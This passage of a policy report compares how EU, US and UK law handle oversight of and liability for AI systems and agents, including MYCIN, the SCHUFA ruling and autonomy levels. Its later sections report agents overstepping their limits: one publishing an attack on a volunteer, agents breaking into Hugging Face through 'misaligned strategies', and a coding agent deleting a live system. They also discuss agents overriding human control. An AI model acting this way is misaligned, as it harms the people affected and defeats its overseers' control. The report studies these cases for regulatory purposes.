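The oversight measures have to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these articles mainly provide for causal power and epistemic access, and do less to make sure that an overseer wants to reduce the risk. Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it, given how often AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial accepted wrong recommendations.

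Under Article 14, high-risk systems can generally act without a person approving each output, provided that someone can oversee them effectively. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent built on a language model easily meets the definition of an AI system, and the guidelines treat a recommendation as a decision once a system applies it automatically. Arranging workshops is not a high-risk use, so the workshop agent might only have to make clear to the venues' staff that they were dealing with AI. If a provider offered the same agent for selecting job applicants, it would probably be high-risk, even though its model and freedom to act were unchanged.

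European law on medical devices also classifies software by its use. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes Snitem, a 2017 ruling of the Court of Justice on software that helps doctors prescribe. The court held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs, drug interactions or excessive doses. According to the paper, the court relied heavily on what the software did rather than on its advertising or instructions. A program that only checked a patient's drugs against a written list of dangerous combinations could therefore be a device, even if a physician still decided what to prescribe.

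### Competent human intervention in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and it had to decide early on which medical programs counted. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, a history by industry authors, report that a draft policy of 1987 exempted four kinds of software from registration and from notifying the agency before sale:

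- general-purpose products;
- products that licensed practitioners made for their own practice;
- products for teaching and non-clinical research;
- products that gave an opportunity for competent human intervention.

A 1989 draft repeated this policy and, according to Watson and colleagues, guided the agency for almost 20 years. Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) explains that the intervention had to be possible before the software affected any patient. MYCIN would have qualified for the exemption, because a physician had to write the prescription. But the exemption required only an opportunity to intervene, and even a hurried physician who was given no explanation of the advice arguably had one.

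By 1996 the FDA was reconsidering the policy. Some people in the industry feared the agency would even regulate satellites and modems used in health care. Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps* reports that regulators gave up on the 1989 approach because they thought a single policy for all medical software had become impractical.

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software from the legal definition of a device. Software that supports clinical decisions is outside the definition if it meets four criteria:

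1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as repeated glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

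The fourth criterion is stricter than the 1980s drafts because it requires that professionals have a chance to understand the advice as well as reject it.

In 2022, the FDA issued guidance on how it would apply the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the agency had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and was holding back innovation. The FDA published the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Neither version is binding.

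Under this guidance, software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options does not meet the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would remain under FDA oversight.

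MYCIN resembles the antibiotic program, but the law might classify it differently because it proposed one therapy at a time when there was probably more than one appropriate option. The 1979 evaluators often disagreed about which therapies were acceptable. A ranked list of therapies would have solved this problem, since the guidance accepts ranked lists.

Urgency would be a bigger obstacle. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Bacterial meningitis can kill quickly, so MYCIN's advice on it would probably make the program a device, even though a physician could type WHY and read the rules. Advice on a less urgent infection might not make it one.

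### Why opaque models strain the review test

The FDA recommends that developers give professionals a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also identify its inputs and flag any that are missing or unexpected. MYCIN's explanations would have met only part of this recommendation, because they left out the evidence for the rules.

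One of the guidance's examples of a device is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The professional has enough time and training to review the advice. However, the program fails the fourth criterion because the professional cannot tell exactly which information it took from the patient's record, how the training cases varied in such things as breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

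The program fails because it discloses too little, not because it learned from data. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression by comparing a patient's details with a database of clinical studies. It also fails, because the user cannot read the full reports or see which studies best match the patient. A program that runs on written rules could fail for the same reason, and one that learned from data could pass if it disclosed enough.

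At an FDA online meeting in March 2026, the agency's Aneesh Deoras addressed a question the audience was likely to have about language models. He said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review, but he did not explain how much would be sufficient (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

The "basis" of a recommendation can mean either the evidence that supports it or the process that produced it. If a language model recommends an antibiotic and cites the right guideline, the physician can check whether the guideline supports the drug, but not whether the guideline led the model to recommend it.

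The guidance recommends both identifying sources and making clear how the software applied its logic to the patient. The mammogram program failed partly because it did not reveal its key variables. Few products based on large language models could pass if the FDA insisted on a full account of how the software reached its answer. Supporting evidence is a more realistic standard where a good guideline exists. It is much less useful for a prediction, such as a patient's chance of surviving an operation, because there may be nothing independent to check the number against.

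The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do. Even if a developer provides everything the professional needs to review the advice, the professional may accept it without reviewing it. Under the statute, the exemption does not depend on how often that happens.

American and European law can classify even very simple software differently. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among its examples of software that is not a device, provided that the professional can review the basis for the warnings. Under the Snitem ruling, the same program is a device in the EU if it uses a patient's data to give such warnings, because the ruling depends on the software's medical function.

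### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions about people, whatever technique produces them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

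The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in the case of a woman identified as OQ, who had applied for a loan and been refused. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

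The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that calculating a credit score was such a decision where the score played a determining role in whether a bank granted credit. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

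The court was concerned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The bank might have to explain it, but generally lacked the information to do so.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

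According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the bank used it. The judgment is therefore harder to avoid than a formal requirement for human approval. An organisation cannot rely only on an employee having the last word, because a court may also look at what usually happens after the computer produces its result.

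The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. As with the approval prompts in Claude Code, a high acceptance rate alone would be hard to interpret. The cases where the program was wrong would be better evidence. If physicians accepted most of a program's wrong prescriptions, it would be hard to argue that they were making the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to a program like MiDAS if a European benefits agency used one, because MiDAS made many of its findings without staff involvement and the penalties had obvious legal effects. A national law could still authorise such a program, since the recitals mention fraud monitoring as a possible purpose, but the law would have to provide safeguards against errors. MiDAS probably falls outside the AI Act because its arithmetic is crude, but Article 22 would apply regardless of how the program reached its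 findings.

### MYCIN and a hospital agent under the three regimes

The hospital agent in this table is the one from the earlier comparison, which orders drugs without a physician's approval, whereas MYCIN only advises. Entries marked "own reading" are interpretations of how the rules apply, made for this report. No court or regulator has confirmed these entries.

| Regime | MYCIN | Hospital agent |
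|---|---|---|
| AI Act: is it AI? | Yes. The guidelines include early medical expert systems. | Yes. It uses a learned model, and its outputs include decisions (own reading). |
| AI Act: which duties? | Probably high-risk as a medical device, with Article 14 applying from August 2028 (own reading). | The same, but with stronger oversight to suit its greater autonomy (own reading). |
| FDA: is it a device? | Probably yes for meningitis, because of the urgency. Possibly no for less urgent infections (own reading). | Yes. It replaces the professional's judgment instead of supporting it (own reading). |
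| GDPR: does Article 22 apply? | Normally no, because the physician decides. Possibly yes if physicians almost always follow it (own reading, from SCHUFA). | Yes, if a drug order affects the patient significantly enough, which seems likely (own reading). |

The GDPR would further restrict the agent because it uses health data. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. A patient who arrives unconscious could not consent, so the hospital would need either a law that covered the case or a physician to make the decision.

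If the first hospital connected MYCIN to the pharmacy and let it prescribe, the program would still be AI under the Act. But the FDA would probably regard it as a device whichever infection it treated, and Article 22 would probably apply to its prescriptions.

The second hospital could instead require a physician to approve each of the agent's orders. In the United States, the agent's status as a device would then depend largely on whether the physician could review the basis of each order in the time available. In the EU, Article 22 might no longer apply, but only if the physician did more than sign the agent's orders.

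## Who answers for an independent agent, and what rules should apply

A physician who has to approve an AI agent's orders may also be the person a patient sues when an order does harm. Liability, which means having to pay for harm or face punishment for it, is different from moral responsibility, which means deserving blame. A person can have one without the other, as when an employer who did nothing wrong has to pay for damage that an employee caused.

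### Who answered for an expert system

Suppose a hospital had bought MYCIN, and a burned patient died after receiving the wrong antibiotic. Victor Yu had supplied the rule about burns, a programmer had entered it, a company had sold the program, and a physician had read the advice and written the prescription. MYCIN never entered routine care, so no court had to decide which of them was liable, but ordinary legal principles suggest an order of responsibility.

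Yu was in much the same position as a textbook author, since he had never met the patient and had written about burned patients in general. American courts have been reluctant to hold people liable for mistakes in general information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply to the publisher. The court added that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

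The programmer would have been at fault for a careless error, such as typing 0.8 instead of 0.08, though the patient's family would normally have sued the programmer's employer. The seller had a contract with the hospital but not with the patient, and it was uncertain whether software counted as a product.

The physician was usually the first to answer for a mistake because he owed this particular patient a duty of care. He had examined the patient, could type WHY to see the rules and was the last person who could have prevented the mistake. He could also lose his licence, and he normally had insurance to pay the claim. Similarly, American courts generally hold that a prescription drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then decides whether to prescribe the drug.

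This order makes sense only if the physician could judge the advice. The number in MYCIN's burn rule combined probability with danger, and the screen did not show this. If the number had misled a physician, the people who wrote the rule would have been partly to blame.

When no professional makes the decision, the organisation using the system is the first to answer for it. Michigan's benefits agency used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without any staff involvement, and the state paid the settlement. Responsibility was clear because officials had chosen a formula that anyone could have checked by hand.

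### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn are different. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. When a machine learns from its own experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
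3. Some of its actions will therefore be ones for which neither of them is responsible.
4. The machine cannot take their place, because it is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

Blame plausibly requires knowledge and control, but legal liability does not always require either. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if they built the cage carefully. So even if Matthias is right about blame, a person injured by an independent agent may still have someone to sue.

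His claim about prediction needs some adjustment for the agents of 2026. Most of them do not change their weights while they work, although their notes and prompts change. Their behaviour is still hard to predict in detail, which is enough for his argument. But people can often foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun may not have expected it to publish an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, in February 2026. Anyone who gives an agent a blog and a combative personality and tells it not to ask questions can foresee that it might publish something offensive.

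The operator also had control in Matthias's sense, since they could have required approval for every article. A person can be responsible for giving up control as well as for how they use it.

A narrower gap remains when a developer tests an agent thoroughly, a firm gives it sensible limits, and it still ruins someone's reputation through an error that nobody could reasonably have expected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody does when a well-maintained bridge collapses in an unprecedented flood. But a published accusation looks like something a person did on purpose, so the victim will probably want an apology as well as money, and an apology from a blameless firm would mean little.

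### Accountable without being responsible

In the same year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders tried to separate accountability from responsibility, which Matthias's argument joins. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they call an agent accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action. Responsibility, in their sense, requires more, including intentions and an understanding of what one is doing. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of something good when it finds a missing person, even though the search is a game to the dog.

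"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" counts a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it and its environment affect each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if its experience can change its operating rules. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of detail in which we describe it. A program that seems to learn when we watch only its behaviour may seem to follow a fixed procedure when we read its code. MYCIN would not count as adaptable at either level, because a consultation never changed its rules.

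Floridi and Sanders propose that when an agent does harm, people can modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without keeping a copy. These remedies make sense without any theory of machine minds. If MJ Rathbun keeps attacking volunteers, its operator should correct it or shut it down, whether or not it understands what an insult is.

But deleting an agent is a weak sanction when somebody can set it up again in an afternoon, and it does not compensate anyone. Timaite and Castelle also identified the danger that blaming the agent will shift blame away from the company behind it. Floridi and Sanders do not intend this, since in their view calling the agent accountable leaves open whether people are responsible too. But "accountable" sounds so much like "responsible" that the distinction may be lost in public statements.

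### Making the deployer pay

A simpler answer is that whoever deploys an agent should answer for it. Trent (2026) argues in *Don't Blame the Bot* that deployers set up the circumstances in which an agent acts. That alone isn't enough to make them responsible, since road builders also create the conditions for car accidents. The better argument is that deployers chose to take the risk, expect to profit from it, and can limit the agent's permissions and buy insurance, while the people affected by the agent usually had no choice.

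In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot, which had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. As the tribunal understood it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similarly makes a business responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

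Inside an organisation, though, the rule can lead to the wrong person being blamed. Management advice often recommends naming one human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, objects that this may put the blame on the nearest employee, who approved a system they did not design and could hardly stop. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest. This is a sound objection to blaming the employee, but not to making the firm pay.

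The deployer may also lack control over the model, which the developer trained. Some developers still leave the customer with the whole risk. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. By contrast, the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, could expose both those who build agents and those who run them to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack into something.

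The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly addresses developers' liability. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of any ability to continue learning. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by saying that the machine learned the fault. But the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so a venue that loses money because an agent booked the wrong month would get nothing under it.

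In *AI Agents Must Not Impersonate Us*, a column published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan, Torres Vila, chairman of the bank BBVA, proposes dividing liability more finely. Customers would answer for the permissions and instructions they give, services such as banks for actions that go beyond those permissions, and the agent's provider for actions that go beyond the instructions. The provider would pay if the firm's owner asked for May and the agent booked June, but the owner would pay if the owner had typed June by mistake.

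Although BBVA has an obvious interest in where these lines fall, they are reasonable for precise instructions. They are hard to apply to vague ones, such as the instruction MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent to respond to comments without asking. It is unclear whether a 1,100-word attack exceeded that instruction.

### Electronic persons

If it is hard to decide which person should be liable, one possibility is to make the agent itself liable. In a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, passed on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would have to make good any damage they caused. The resolution was not a law, and Parliament described the status as something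 for the long run.

A legal person does not need a mind. A company, for example, can own money, sign contracts and lose in court. A venue could find it convenient to sue an agent in the same way, without first working out which of several businesses had caused the problem.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing a proposal to give robots legal personality. They thought the proposal overrated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fits robots, because the model for natural persons would give robots human rights, and the models for companies and trusts rely on human beings to direct them.

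A more practical difficulty is that the agent may not have enough money to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose an agent is a legal person with £1,000, and it causes a loss of £50,000. The victim recovers only £1,000, and the firm that set up the agent keeps its profits. The law could require the firm to give the agent enough capital or insurance. But if the firm has to insure against the damage, the victim can claim on that insurance without the agent being a legal person. The case for personhood would be stronger if an agent had property that belonged to nobody else, or goals that nobody had given it, but none of the agents described so far has either.

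The Parliament itself moved away from the idea. Its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI started from the premise that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

A less famous but possibly more useful passage of the 2017 resolution proposed that liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot had received and its degree of autonomy, so that the more autonomous the robot, the greater the responsibility of whoever trained it. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion that autonomy reduces the responsibility of everyone involved.

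### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues go further and hold that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all. They collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, drew up a list of the values involved, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each fares as autonomy increases. Their reasoning can be put in four premises:

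- The higher an agent's level of autonomy, the more control people give up.
- The more control people give up, the greater the risks to people.
- An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override whatever human control is left.
- Semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

People give up control as the level rises almost by definition, because the levels describe whether people or the system determine what the program does next. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no influence on what the program does, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. But people can control a program's steps without controlling its effects. People wrote every step of MiDAS, so a system like it would sit at or below the bottom of this scale, yet MiDAS still took money from thousands of innocent people.

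The link between lost control and risk holds for many of the values. Language models make errors at every level, and an agent that acts on one error can build others on top of it. For some values, Mitchell and colleagues find that autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For example, more autonomy would make an agent more helpful in guiding a blind person through a busy staircase. They surveyed what people say about agents rather than counting injuries, so their evidence establishes which risks are plausible but not how fast they grow. Human control also does not always reduce risk, as Green showed with the judges who overrode a program's advice.

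The premise about code is the most important, and recent events support it. OpenAI, as quoted by Dickinson Wright, attributes its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nobody had designed those agents to operate without limits. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code without harm, so the danger is in doing so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent belongs in the top class if its constraints fail, whatever its developer intended.

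Semi-autonomous systems are better only if the control people keep over them works. A supervisor with three seconds to approve each action adds very little control. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the nature of human involvement matters.

Their argument is a good reason not to release an agent that can remove its own limits, and to test an agent's limits before relying on them. It is a weaker reason to ban developing such agents in every setting, since researchers might need to study one in isolation, though the Hugging Face incident showed how isolation can fail. The argument also doesn't establish that a system lower on the scale is safe.

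### Whether consequences matter more

Many people would rather base rules on what a system can do to others than on how independently it acts. According to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*, organisations that responded to UK regulators preferred enforcement aimed at real-world impact rather than the technology. Businesses have an interest in avoiding new rules, but two hypothetical cases show why the idea is attractive.

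In one, a program recommends doses of a dangerous drug, and a physician approves each. In the other, an agent books a company's internal meetings without asking anyone. A rough estimate of the yearly harm from either is:

actions × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches in time × harm per error

Suppose the dosing program makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and physicians miss half of the wrong ones. Then ten patients a year receive a wrong dose, and some may die. Suppose the booking agent makes 50,000 bookings a year, 2 per cent of them are also wrong, and nobody catches the errors beforehand. Then it schedules 1,000 meetings at the wrong time, and at £20 each the loss is £20,000. The dosing program needs stricter rules, even though physicians supervise it.

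Checking the bookings might cost more than it saves. At 30 seconds each, it would take about 417 hours and cost £12,500 at £30 an hour, while a checker who caught half of the errors would save £10,000. Some companies already impose rules that ignore this difference. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* describes contracts in which large buyers forbid their suppliers to use any AI agents, even for scheduling or restocking within the suppliers' own systems.

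Independence still matters because it affects the share of errors that people catch. Without the physicians, the dosing program would harm twenty patients instead of ten. Duties should therefore increase with independence, but much faster where the possible harm is severe.

Judging a system by its consequences is difficult because someone has to predict them. A regulator would learn more from the worst thing an agent's permissions allow than from the purpose its owner has in mind. The agent that used its blog and web access against Scott Shambaugh was meant to fix bugs in scientific software, which sounds about as harmless as booking meetings. An agent that books meetings is harmless only if it can do nothing else.

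### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who grade agents by the role left to the user, propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates to developers. Other developers, and other agents, could use a certificate to learn how a particular agent behaves. Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help with assessing risks, designing safety measures and building systems in which several agents work together.

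A developer would have to submit an agent for outside assessment and keep its behaviour within the terms of a certificate describing how much the agent involves its user. A firm choosing an agent could compare certificates instead of relying on advertising. A venue manager dealing with the agent would gain less, because the certificate does not cover whether the agent can pay the bill or who will answer a complaint.

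The scheme would work best for agents that a company runs on its own computers. With software such as OpenClaw, the operator can rewrite the agent's personality, swap its model and remove the need for approval in a few minutes, which would make the certificate inaccurate. Certificates would also need to state the agent's permissions, since a calculator and a payment agent could both run all day without supervision, but the payment agent could do more harm.

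### Gaps in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to agents but contains no rules written for them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) identifies gaps in five areas.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes a correct answer exists. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The Act also requires robustness, but Gardhouse and Oueslati think it focuses on technical backups and overlooks failures such as gradual shifts in an agent's objectives.

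They point out that the companies that provide the models must address dangerous uses, while those who build agents on them have only general security duties. The Act's list of attacks does not name prompt injection, but it does include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and a court could easily count a hidden command as one.

The Act leaves a gap in privacy because its data rules assume a fixed set of data that a developer can examine before release, whereas an agent keeps gathering information as it works, often from parts of life that its user would keep separate. On equity, the Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, but many private employers are exempt, and the assessment is periodic. Gardhouse and Oueslati would prefer continuous monitoring.

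Their most serious criticism for independent agents concerns the oversight rules. Article 14's stop button works only if stopping is safe and someone can still undo the damage. An agent that has already paid a supplier has no safe state to return to. They mention a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon disputed press accounts and blamed a user error in setting access controls. If Amazon is right, the case still supports their point, since the useful protection would have been tighter permissions set in advance rather than a faster way to stop the agent.

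Gardhouse and Oueslati want changes to technical standards and official guidance rather than a new law. Standards for high-risk systems would specify how to supervise an agent, manage the data it continuously collects and measure its performance on open-ended tasks. Guidance for model providers would cover loss of control and harm that arises only when several agents interact.

Developers would then know what to build, including automatic logs and detectors for unusual behaviour. Deployers would have a better way to control an agent than a stop button. People dealing with a high-risk agent would be protected indirectly, through fewer errors and better records if they complain. The workshop agent's venue would gain almost nothing, because arranging workshops is not a high-risk use.

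### What four UK regulators expect

The UK has no general AI law, and its regulators have chosen to apply the laws they already enforce. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement sets out "how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents". On 16 November the four wrote a letter to ministers, which also gives their expectations of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

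Developers need to talk to regulators before launch and comply with existing law from the first day. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, written for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) expects firms to build in privacy from the start and to be able to demonstrate their compliance continuously. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA says that an agent that gives financial advice or arranges credit may need authorisation, even if its developer calls itself a technology provider.

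Deployers of an agent keep their existing duties. A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if the bank bought the agent from someone else. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent, and what liability they would take on if they did.

Consumers should be able to find out who is responsible and how to get problems put right. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the joint statement asks businesses to think about both, and about disclosing commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. An agent that reads its user's contacts also handles the data of people who never signed up for it. They have some protection too, because the ICO's expectations extend to the wider public, as Malcolm's post makes clear.

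The first large test was Meta's personal agent, Muse. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the ICO. This suggests that existing powers are enough to make a large company respond. The case also shows how duties can grow as an agent becomes more independent, without a special law for agents, because an update that lets an agent take a new action or reduces human supervision can bring it under further rules.

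The regulators' position leaves some questions open. Malcolm concedes that agents raise new questions about how data protection law applies, and the ICO's guidance is not due until spring 2027. The joint statement also concerns products that firms sell to consumers. Unlike Meta, an anonymous hobbyist who runs free software at home has no senior managers or consumer terms. Someone in Shambaugh's position in the UK could try suing for defamation, but he would first have to find out whom to sue.
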